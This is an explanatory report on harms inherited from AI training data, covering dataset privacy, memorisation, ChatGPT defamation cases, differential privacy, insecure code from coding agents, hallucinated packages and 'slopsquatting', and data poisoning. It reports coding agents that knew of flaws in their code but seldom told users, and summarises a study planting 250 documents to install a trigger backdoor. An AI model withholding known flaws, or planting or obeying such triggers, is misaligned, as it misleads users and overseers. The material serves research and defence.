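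Hong and colleagues did not label skin tone, so their comparison cannot show whether blurring protects some racial groups less than others. It might also hide part of such a gap, because it counted a missed face only if Rekognition detected it. If both detectors struggle with dark skin, the count leaves out the people with the least protection.

Blurring a face, even perfectly, doesn't remove personal information from the caption. The researchers found 142 image-text pairs in their sample that linked a full name to a race, religion or sexual orientation, and all but three showed a face. In 22 of them, the caption identified someone as LGBTQ+. One was a school student who had given a photograph to a news site for an article about a queer event. Exposing such details can do more harm than exposing a job title, so two groups that appear in a dataset equally often could still face unequal risks.

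### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

CommonPool overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known images. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) reports more than 3,000 suspected instances.

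LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December. It had filtered for illegal content before publication, according to its notice that day (LAION, 2023), but the filters had evidently failed.

A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared in August 2024 with 5.5 billion pairs. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied hashes of known abuse images (LAION, 2024). A hash is a short code computed from a file, so LAION could find matches without anyone opening a picture. It removed 2,236 matching links, including 1,008 that Thiel had reported as live. Many of the others probably no longer worked.

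LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but the figure covers only material that the organisations had already catalogued. The hashes LAION used also change when someone resizes or edits a picture, so altered copies can go undetected.

LAION also acted on 399 links from Human Rights Watch to images that might reveal private information about children. It could confirm only some of them but removed every match. Datasets of this size are too large to clean through case-by-case reports. If the rate in Hong's sample holds across CommonPool, about six million of its images show a young child whose face the software failed to blur.

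Cleaning a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's improvements but called for withdrawing the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. Runway removed one of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, around the time the cleaned dataset appeared.

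### When models reproduce their training data

Early studies established that some models reproduce documents from their training data, though a document's presence in a corpus does not mean that a model will reproduce it. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) notes that researchers recovered people's names and addresses from GPT-2. Hong and colleagues cite later work that extracted more than a thousand training images from diffusion models and personal information from ChatGPT.

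Repetition in the training data greatly affects whether a model reproduces a passage. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured how often two open language models, Comma and DFM, reproduced passages from one of their training corpora. The table groups the passages by how often they occur in that corpus, with the number of passages in brackets.

| Model | Once | 2–9 times | 10 times or more |
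|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |

The last group has only 26 passages, so its rates could be off by about 20 points, but they would still be far above 1%. Text that appears this often may well be a licence or a standard notice rather than anyone's private details. But personal documents can also spread. In the CommonPool sample, 20 of the 168 résumés had copies on several image-hosting sites.

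Image generators show the same effect. For *From Modes to Memories* (2026), researchers trained a small generator on a standard set of tiny photographs, repeating 64 of them between 2 and 800 times. Of the 50,000 pictures it generated, 16,605 (33%) were copies of a repeated photograph, although the repeated photographs made up only about 20 to 25% of the training data, depending on how the researchers added the copies.

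Corpus size also affects what a model memorizes. *Hubble* (2025) trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the training text contained passages planted to simulate risks, such as invented biographies and book extracts. A password that appeared once was more likely to stay in the model if the corpus was small. Models could also forget planted text that appeared early in training and never again.

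*Hubble* therefore recommends larger corpora, with sensitive text placed early in training. But collecting more web pages also brings in more people's data, so each person's risk may fall while more people are put at risk.

One person's data can affect another's privacy. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked email addresses during training and found that models often began to reveal an address some time after seeing it, once they had trained on other people's similar details. This delayed memorisation was about three times as common as immediate memorisation. Hong and colleagues also cite evidence that removing some personal details can lead a model to memorise those that remain. Deleting one person's data at their request may therefore shift some of the privacy risk to someone else.

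Developers have reduced memorisation in newer models. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) both report much lower rates than for earlier models, and neither found personal information in the outputs that matched training text. This result is more reassuring because the software used to detect personal information tends to flag too much rather than too little.

But these tests check for long passages that match the original almost word for word. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes this verbatim memorisation from associative memorisation, in which a model links a detail to a person's name. A model that gives someone's phone number in a new sentence could pass these tests.

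Much of the evidence on image generators still concerns old models. *Finding DoRI* (2025) notes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that produce memorised images, which rules out comparable studies of newer systems. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) examined 61 memorised images and found a close pixel-by-pixel copy for only five. A looser comparison found 31 matches, compared with 11 for images outside the memorised set. Stable Diffusion had mostly stored the pictures' layout rather than their exact content, and layout is less likely to expose a particular person.

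### Rare groups and missing evidence

A model is unlikely to reproduce a text that appears only once in its training data, but the risk may be higher if the text belongs to a rare category. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research on multilingual models, which found that among similar languages, those with less training text tended to be memorised more.

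A plausible reason is that a model can predict common kinds of text from thousands of similar examples. For unusual kinds, it has fewer patterns to draw on, so memorizing an example does more to reduce its errors. If so, a model would work less well for speakers of smaller languages and also be more likely to reveal their personal data.

It is unclear whether the same holds for racial minorities, disabled people or other groups. The memorisation rates above are averages over a model or a corpus, so they do not show whose details a model reproduces. The CommonPool audit has a similar gap because its text analysis concentrated on English. Personal data in other languages is probably harder for automatic tools to find and therefore remove.

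Reweighting could also worsen exposure for a small group if a developer gives pictures of that group extra weight so that a generator draws the group more often.

### Guessing what nobody disclosed

A model can reveal a sensitive trait that its training data never states about the person. In tests by CommonPool's creators, models trained on images with blurred faces could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance. Faces that the blurring missed may have helped, but hair, clothing and surroundings also provide clues. Similarly, the hiring models in Karvonen and Marks's study responded to a historically Black college on a résumé that didn't mention race.

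These guesses come from the same co-occurrences that produce stereotypes. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a trait after a cue, such as a hobby or a turn of phrase:

P(trait | cue) = P(cue | trait) × P(trait) / P(cue)

Suppose 1% of people have a certain illness, and the cue appears in the writing of 50% of them but only 5% of everyone else. People with both the illness and the cue make up 0.5% of the population, and people with only the cue make up 4.95%. The probability of illness given the cue is therefore 0.5 / 5.45, or about 9%.

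People with the cue are nine times as likely to have the illness, but a system that treats all of them as ill will be wrong about ten in eleven. The eleventh person loses control of private medical information. Deleting names and diagnoses from the corpus would not prevent either harm as long as the association remains.

### False claims about real people

Learned associations can also lead a model to link the wrong person to a crime. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, ChatGPT described a long-serving court reporter as a criminal after mixing him up with the cases he had covered. His name presumably appeared near words for crimes on many web pages, so the model could have learned a damaging association even if every page was accurate.

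The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, is harder to explain. In August 2024, he asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. But noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) says that the answer also gave the correct number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. Holmen has no public profile, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*.

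The privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. The group argues that OpenAI broke the European rule that personal data must be accurate, and it wants the company to delete the false output and adjust the model. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI replied that the answer came from an older version of ChatGPT, before it gained web search. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story.

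Web search may correct an answer while leaving the error in the model. When noyb complained in 2024 about a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could block the information for certain prompts but not correct it. Ireland's data protection authority now leads the Holmen case, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026.

The training data may not have caused the murder story. Holmen had made several other searches that day, including one for his brother, and noyb accepts that they could have influenced the answer. Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* that models also have trouble with facts that appear only once or rarely in their data. A model asked about a private person has little information about them and may fill the gap with details common in stories of that kind.

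If so, stereotypes could affect who gets accused of what. The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested convicted imaginary defendants more often when the defendants wrote in African American English, so a model might also invent crimes more often for some names than for others. The Holmen complaint provides no evidence either way. A researcher could test this by asking models about invented people whose names suggest different backgrounds and counting the false accusations.

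### Where privacy and fairness conflict

Researchers usually need to know which group each person belongs to before they can measure bias, and that information is sensitive. Girrbach and colleagues could trace gender bias only after labelling the people in LAION-400M, but labels on individual pictures could also help someone search for people of a particular race. Without labels, a disparity can go unnoticed, as the missing skin-tone data in the CommonPool audit illustrates.

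A developer can reduce the conflict between checking for bias and protecting privacy by keeping labels for only a small sample, restricting access to them and publishing only totals. Volunteers can also state their own race and gender, as people in the Chicago Face Database did. But a small sample contains few members of small groups, so estimates of bias are least reliable for those groups, which may need them most. European law permits some use of sensitive data for bias checks, under certain conditions.

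The second conflict concerns differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of a computation. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn from the finished model about whether a particular record was in the data. To achieve this, developers usually cap how far each example can move the model in a training step, then add random noise to the combined change.

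Google used differential privacy to train the language model *VaultGemma* (2025). Its researchers tested the model with about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, but they detected some in every other Gemma model they compared. VaultGemma used an older design and training recipe, so later improvements to either do not explain the result.

The guarantee of differential privacy applies to a single record, but a person may appear in several. If δ is zero and ε is 1, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. If the same résumé appears in five records, the limit rises to e⁵, or about 148, which is hardly any protection. Developers therefore still need to remove duplicates.

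The noise can also reduce accuracy more for small groups. Suppose each example moves a model by one unit, and the noise is typically 10 units. If 1,000 examples share a pattern, together they move the model by 1,000 units, and the noise alters that change by about 1%. If a pattern appears only in 20 examples from a small group, they move the model by 20 units, and the noise alters that change by about 50%. Capping can reduce accuracy further, because unusual examples often produce larger changes, which are cut back more.

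The loss will be smaller where the group's examples resemble everyone else's, because the model can then learn from all of them together. It will be larger for something like a dialect, whose distinctive grammar appears in few other texts. VaultGemma's memorisation result cannot show how large the loss is in practice. To measure it, researchers would have to compare accuracy for each group between models trained with and without the noise, which would again require knowing who belongs to each group.

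## Security flaws from public code and uneven language coverage

Much of the text in a training corpus is computer code, and models that learn to program from it pick up its authors' unsafe habits. A common one occurs when a program looks something up in a database. The program sends a command in a language called SQL, and the command often has to include something a user typed, such as a name. These two lines of Python do the same job:

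```python
# Joining strings
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Parameterised query
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

Both lines find a user called Smith. The first fails for O'Brien because the database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name and reads the rest as part of the command. So someone who types SQL instead of a name may be able to read or delete other people's records, an attack known as SQL injection. The second line sends the name separately from the command, so the database never treats it as a command.

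Suppose 60% of public code examples build database queries by joining strings, which can leave them open to injection, and 40% use parameters. A model that has learned these proportions exactly will join strings 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 69% of the time at 0.5. This bias is inherited in the same statistical sense as a surplus of men in generated pictures of engineers. The goal is clearer for code, because no query should be open to injection, while people disagree about what share of pictured engineers should be women.

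### From Copilot to coding agents

The first large test came soon after GitHub released Copilot, a tool that completes code as a programmer types. GitHub acknowledged that Copilot's training data included code with insecure patterns. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs, each designed so that an obvious completion could contain a known weakness. They requested up to 25 completions for each and obtained 1,689 usable programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable. In the main group, 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable.

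Pearce and colleagues chose situations in which mistakes were likely, so their 40% figure is not a rate for everyday code. Studies of other tasks have found very different rates. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites one study that found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of 331,000 C programs from nine models, and another that found exploitable flaws in at least 11% of 2,500 websites written by GPT-4.

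The measured rate of flaws also depends on how they are detected. In another test of Copilot cited there, the scanning program CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while human reviewers found it in 74% of the same samples. Pearce and colleagues used CodeQL for most of their software scenarios. They also did not check whether the programs worked, so a program that did nothing could be counted as secure.

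Newer tests run the finished program, check that it works and then attack it. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages. They removed the code around each flaw, from a single function to most of a project, and asked a coding agent to write it again. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs by itself. The instructions described what the software should do but didn't mention security.

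The six agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attack for only 25.1%. The researchers repeated all the tasks with four of the other agents, adding one sentence that asked for secure code. The table gives percentages of the 450 tasks.

| Model | Working code, no reminder | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
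|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 37.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

Wu and colleagues also favoured difficult flaws, whose repair had required changes to many lines and files, so these rates too are probably worse than those for ordinary work. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and they used Qwen to help write the tests. Qwen ranked in the middle of the models tested, so this does not seem to have given it an advantage.

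### Training code, vague instructions or the surrounding project?

Pearce and colleagues theorized that Copilot's flaws came from its training code. They did not know how common each flaw was in that code, so they could not compare those rates with their results.

Some of the flaws seem to be inherited from public code. When Pearce and colleagues asked for code to store passwords, Copilot often used MD5, a method that programmers once considered safe but have since abandoned. Old code stays online, so a model can learn obsolete practices from it.

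Security experts working with Wu and colleagues also found evidence of direct copying. In the 20 failed attempts they examined from each agent, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw. The agents had no internet access, so they could not have looked it up. The same kind of memorisation exposes personal data, but here it puts users of the new software at risk.

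Agents can repeat a program's security mistake without having memorised that program, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. The 35 Java scenarios came from vulnerabilities in companies' own code, which the models are less likely to have seen. On average, the agents produced working and secure code for 17.8% of the Java tasks, compared with about 21% of all tasks. This comparison is rough because the Java tasks included more of the weaknesses that agents rarely avoid.

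Vague instructions explain part of the problem. Adding one sentence to the prompt nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate, so the model must already have been able to avoid many of the flaws. But its tendency to write insecure code by default could still come from its training data. An image generator that draws mostly male engineers by default will still draw a woman when the prompt asks for one. Similarly, a model can write safer code when asked for security than it would by default.

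Other flaws arise because the instructions lack information that good training code could not supply. The six agents' average success rate was 34% on tasks that require correct memory handling, where the necessary checks are part of ordinary careful programming. It was under 1% on tasks where the program must withhold certain information, because the agent has to work out which information is sensitive. A human programmer with the same instructions might also get this wrong. The reminder hardly helped with these tasks.

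The code already in a project also has a large effect on the security of the code Copilot generates. Pearce and colleagues tried 17 versions of one database task. With the basic prompt, 6 of Copilot's 25 programs were vulnerable to SQL injection. When they added another function with a safe query to the file, none of the 18 programs were vulnerable, but when the added function had an unsafe query, 17 of 18 were.

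Five years later, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) found the same tendency in much more capable systems. The researchers took 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects and prepared two versions of each project. The task was identical in both, but similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one version and unsafe in the other. Five agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted each task five times in each version.

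On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower in the unsafe projects. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. These gaps combine the harm from bad examples with the benefit of good ones, because the researchers could not create a neutral version of a real project. In a separate test, three agents wrote new web applications beside existing ones that they did not need to use. Unsafe neighbours lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours, and safe neighbours raised it by 4.4.

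The agents mostly repeated the specific kinds of mistake they had seen. Neighbouring applications with flaws that could not occur in the new task had only small and inconsistent effects. In the C and C++ tasks, telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security in general, narrowed it to between 11 and 32.

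In these experiments, the flaw comes immediately from the project rather than the training corpus. Training still contributes, because pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in the way it began, and new code in most projects resembles the old. To separate the two influences, a developer could train one model on ordinary public code and another on the same code with one unsafe pattern repaired, then give both the same tasks with no surrounding project. Pearce, Wu, Sun and their colleagues all tested finished models, so their results make inheritance likely but don't show how much of the problem it explains.

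A flaw that enters a project this way can become an example for the next agent. Sun and colleagues tested only one step of this process, so it is unknown whether projects become less secure over time. But flaws have more and more opportunities to spread this way. The researchers cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents every day at work.

### Packages that do not exist

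Programmers usually download packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Some of the packages that language models recommend do not exist.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. To find out which packages the code needed, they looked for installation commands and also asked the model that had written it. Of the resulting 2.23 million package names, 19.7% were not in the registries. Without repeats, there were 205,474 invented names. The rate was 5.2% for three commercial GPT models and 21.7% for the open models.

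In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment with five leading models and checked the package names against the live registries. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same rate as the commercial models in the earlier study. Open models no longer did worse than commercial ones, as they had in that study.

Such counts depend on careful checking. Churilov had to remove 26 names from an earlier list because they were correct in the code and only differed from the name of the package. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Counting Python's built-in modules as inventions would have raised the rate to 32.3%.

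It is less clear that the models inherited these invented package names from their training data. Spracklen and colleagues expected many of the names to belong to packages that had once existed, but deleted packages accounted for only 0.17% of the invented Python names. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, so the models sometimes confused the two languages. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real Python package, so simple misspelling was not the main cause. Most names were also unique to one of the 16 models, although several of the models were closely related.

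A likely explanation is that models learn from their training data how programmers usually name packages, then invent plausible names that follow the same patterns. Spracklen and colleagues leave the cause open.

The errors are dangerous because many are predictable. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name, ten times each. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Anyone with access to the model can therefore find names that it will keep recommending. If an attacker publishes a harmful package under one of these names, developers who follow the model's advice will install it, and it can spread to other software that depends on theirs.

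This is a supply-chain risk because the danger enters through a component rather than the developer's own code. The obvious safeguard, checking that a package exists, no longer helps once the attacker has created it. The attack's name, "slopsquatting", came from a conversation in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

Churilov found that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries removed. After the tests, someone published malware under another of the names. This doesn't prove that the attackers got the names from a language model, since they might have picked names that people also tend to guess.

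Spracklen and colleagues tried several remedies on two open models. The table gives the percentage of package names that were invented.

| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| Supplying a list of relevant real packages | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| Having the model check its own answer | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| Further training on answers with only real packages | 2.7 | 10.3 |
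| All three | 2.4 | 9.3 |

Further training worked best, but it reduced the share of standard coding problems DeepSeek solved from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama, which was weaker to begin with, dropped from 19.6% to 16.4%. Supplying real package names requires no retraining, and in the 2026 test of eight models it cut the average rate from 24.7% to 11.5%.

### Models that find flaws

Language models can also make software safer. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, lists examining code for known vulnerabilities and suggesting improvements among the benefits of these models. If models can reliably find the flaws they write, having them review their code might remove most of those inherited from training data.

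After three of their agents had written vulnerable code, Sun and colleagues asked each one whether its work contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. The researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the figure does not show how often an agent would raise a false alarm about safe code.

The agents seldom volunteered this knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user of the flaw in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When asked to explain their code, the agents said in about three quarters of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Models do not always explain their own behaviour accurately, but this explanation is consistent with the experiment.

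Finding an error also does not guarantee a good correction. DeepSeek could identify most of the package names it had invented, but letting it check and rewrite its answers up to five times reduced the rate of invented names only from 16.1% to 13.0%. Some of the rewritten answers probably contained newly invented names.

A different model may be a better reviewer. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six agents produced working and secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. Choosing among their solutions could achieve at most 44%, because someone would still have to recognise which one was secure.

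The evidence therefore supports reviewing security as a separate step instead of relying on the agent to report problems unasked. It also supports fixing a project's existing flaws before an agent adds code to it, since agents copy both good and bad examples.

### Languages with little training data

Copilot's makers had far less public code to train it on in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, than in Python or C. Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot on 18 Verilog scenarios, and it produced an average of 11 usable programs for each, compared with 20 in the main software scenarios. For one Verilog scenario it produced none. It often mixed in features of related languages or confused two of Verilog's basic data types.

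Of the usable Verilog programs, 28% were vulnerable, a lower rate than for Python or C. This doesn't mean Copilot wrote safer Verilog, because the weaknesses were different and the researchers judged them by hand. Still, the results show that scarce data can make a model less competent without making its usable code measurably less secure.

More data does not guarantee better results either. Spracklen and colleagues found a higher rate of invented packages in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%), although npm has about nine times as many packages as PyPI. Wu and colleagues found that agents did worse in PHP and Go than in C or Python, but they attribute much of the difference to the kinds of flaw in each language's tasks.

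The imbalance between human languages is much greater. Al Ghussin and colleagues found only a few hundred web documents in Chichewa from Malawi. A model trained on so little text in a language may misunderstand requests in it, and its safeguards may fail for the same reason.

A model learns in post-training which requests to refuse and which topics need care. What it learns from English examples can carry over to another language only to the extent that it recognises the same meaning there. Otherwise, it may give dangerous medical advice that it would have withheld in English, or refuse a harmless question because one word looks suspicious. Developers often add a separate filter that checks requests and answers, but a filter trained on the same uneven data is likely to miss the same cases. These failures can also affect people who are only asking for help in their own language.

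The amount of training text in a language did not clearly predict the number of stereotypes in the stories Le Jeune and colleagues studied, so it may not reliably predict weak safeguards either. The size of the gap in safeguards has to be measured for each model and language.

Safety tests in smaller languages share a weakness with security tests that ignore whether a program works. A model that writes nonsense in Chichewa will give few harmful answers, so a test that counts only harmful answers will rate it as safe. A fair test also has to record useful answers and mistaken refusals. Fluent speakers need to judge the responses, because an automatic judge may be no better at the language than the model being tested.

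## How inherited bias differs from deliberate misuse

In deliberate misuse, a person uses a model to cause harm, for example by writing malware or running a scam. Inherited bias can appear when the user means no harm and asks only for a picture of an engineer or a ranking of job applicants. Safeguards that refuse dangerous requests don't prevent this bias because the requests are ordinary.

| | Inherited bias | Deliberate misuse |
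|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nobody aims at the harm | Somebody aims at it |
| Trigger | An ordinary request | A request with a harmful purpose |
| Frequency | A small effect across many uses | A large effect in few uses |
| Visibility | Usually only in totals | Often in a single incident |
| Victims | Members of a group, whoever they are | People the user picks out or manages to reach |
| Remedy | Change the data, the training or the way people use the model | Refuse the request, ban the account or prosecute the user |

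Every row has exceptions. A memorised home address can harm someone in a single output, and a careful scammer may go unnoticed for months. The frequencies are also hard to compare because data are limited. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent is well documented, but systematic data on how common it is remain limited.

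An employer who asks a model to rank applicants sends the same request whether the ranking turns out fair or not, so a filter has no harmful request to refuse and the developer has no reason to ban the account. Measures against misuse can also add to bias. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) warns that efforts to reduce toxic language can make a model work less well for some social groups. Refusals can also affect some groups more than others, as with the two open models that refused more requests when the user claimed to be a Black man.

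### A small skew and a serious attack

Suppose a hiring tool screens 10 million applications in a year, half of them from group A and half from group B. It selects 30% of A and 28% of B for interviews. If it had selected both groups at A's rate, group B would have had 100,000 more interviews.

The tool easily passes the four-fifths rule because group B's interview rate is 93% of group A's. It rejects 3.6 million applicants from group B. About one in 36 of them would have had an interview if B's rate had matched A's, but no rejected applicant can tell whether they are one of these. An auditor comparing random samples would need about 8,000 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level.

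Suppose someone uses a model to write malware that shuts down a hospital for a week, and two patients die. Investigators can name the victims and trace the attacker's account. Banning the account may stop this attacker, but it does nothing for job applicants who don't get interviews because of a model's inherited bias.

If one interview in ten leads to a job, group B loses 10,000 jobs because of the skew. Arithmetic can't determine which harm is worse, because there is no agreed way to weigh jobs against lives. Many people would consider the attack worse. But a company that counts only incidents would record the attack and not the skew.

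The figure of 100,000 also depends on the baseline. If employers hold a fixed number of interviews, equal treatment would give both groups a 29% rate, and group B has lost only 50,000. If human recruiters had previously left a four-point gap, the tool has halved it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US standards agency, deals with this problem by choosing examples in which people end up worse off than they would have been without AI. By that strict test, a tool that halves the old gap does no harm overall, though a rejected applicant could reasonably disagree.

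NIST also warns about "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter may succeed with another, but if every employer uses the same model, that applicant may be rejected everywhere. Some people may therefore be harmed much more than a two-point average suggests.

### How risk classifications draw the line

Several general classifications of AI risk separate bias from misuse, in different ways. Weidinger and colleagues, who worked mainly at the AI company DeepMind, sort 21 risks into six areas. They trace discrimination largely to the choice of training data and put attempts by users or product developers to cause harm in a separate area.

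*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The database classifies risks by cause, including intent, and by the kind of harm. It lists 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, with the intent unclear in the rest. These shares show how often the source documents describe each kind of risk, not how often the harm occurs.

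The German guide by Alt and colleagues sorts risks by origin into proper use, misuse and attacks. In misuse, the model works as designed and a person exploits its output. In an attack, someone interferes with the model or extracts information from it. NIST lists twelve risks without sorting them by intent, but suggests an optional grouping in a footnote.

| Classification | Where bias belongs | Where deliberate harm by users belongs |
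|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Malicious uses |
| Slattery and colleagues | Discrimination and toxicity | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Alt and colleagues | Proper use | Misuse |
| NIST, optional grouping | Technical or model risks | Misuse by humans |
| Bengio and colleagues | Outside the scope | Malicious use |

NIST classifies trusting a model too much as misuse by humans, while the German classification by Alt and colleagues puts it under proper use. A recruiter who follows a biased recommendation without wanting to discriminate would therefore be misusing the software under NIST's classification but using it properly under the German one. The German classification fits better if misuse means deliberate harm.

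Privacy risks can arise with or without deliberate misuse. NIST lists privacy in all three of its optional groups. Alt and colleagues distinguish three cases: a model may reveal personal data in ordinary use, a user may use it to identify people in anonymised records, and an attacker may try to extract its training data.

The largest disagreement is over whether to include bias at all. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias and privacy, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left fairness to other assessments and did not conclude that bias had become unimportant. One such assessment is by a United Nations scientific panel, whose preliminary report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, is dated 1 July 2026. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report still covers some inherited problems,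 including flawed code, which it lists among malfunctions, and worse performance in languages that are less common in the training data.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* defines malfunctions as cases in which systems fail or operate outside intended parameters. "Malfunction" is therefore an awkward name for inherited bias, because a model that exactly reproduces the skew of its corpus has learned what its training rewarded.

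Weidinger and colleagues point out that a risk's origin does not determine its remedy. For example, leaks of personal data originate in the training corpus, but developers can reduce them by restricting who may use the model as well as by cleaning the corpus.

### Planted training data

Data poisoning means deliberately planting material in a training corpus to change how a model behaves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much material this takes. For the study, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

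The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

An inherited skew depends on proportions in the training data. If a corpus has 100,000 pictures of engineers and a quarter show women, adding 250 more pictures of women raises their share by only about 0.2 percentage points. In the poisoning experiments, however, the number of planted documents mattered far more than their share, probably because the trigger phrase hardly occurs elsewhere, so ordinary text does not contradict what the model learns from the planted documents.

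The result therefore does not show that 250 documents could make a model prejudiced in ordinary conversation, where much other text deals with the same groups. The researchers also tested simple behaviours, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect in a related experiment.

If someone plants documents in the training data so that a trigger makes the model misbehave, the behaviour is intended and so is not inherited bias, even if an innocent user later sets it off by accident. But the planted documents reach the model the same way ordinary prejudice does, through web pages that nobody checked before training. Refusing harmful requests does not stop the attack, and ordinary bias tests will probably miss it because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. Developers have to examine where their data came from, and investigators can pursue the person who planted the documents.

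### Propaganda written for crawlers

Propaganda is harder to classify, and Alt and colleagues discuss it in two places. Under proper use, they warn that a model may repeat propaganda from its training data. Under attacks, they describe people who supply new content to influence a model.

A government newspaper may print a false story to mislead its readers. If a crawler then copies the story into training data, the model's resulting bias is inherited. If the same government instead posts the story on websites that hardly anyone visits, hoping that crawlers will collect it, the model's bias is deliberate. The model may learn the same thing in both cases, so tests of its outputs cannot distinguish them. Investigators would have to find out who runs the websites and whether the sites have any real readers.

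Without a trigger phrase, propaganda has to compete with everything else on its subject. If a million web pages already cover a subject, 800 planted pages make up less than 0.1% of the total. But if only 200 pages cover a local election, the same 800 make up 80%. Languages with little text online are probably vulnerable for the same reason. One determined propagandist could publish more pages in Chichewa than the few hundred researchers found from Malawi. Collecting more genuine text in such languages would reduce inherited bias and make it harder to plant propaganda.

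Cleaning the training data does not protect a system that reads web pages while it answers, as Google's AI Overviews do. Alt and colleagues treat manipulating such reference material as a separate attack.

### Exploiting a predictable error

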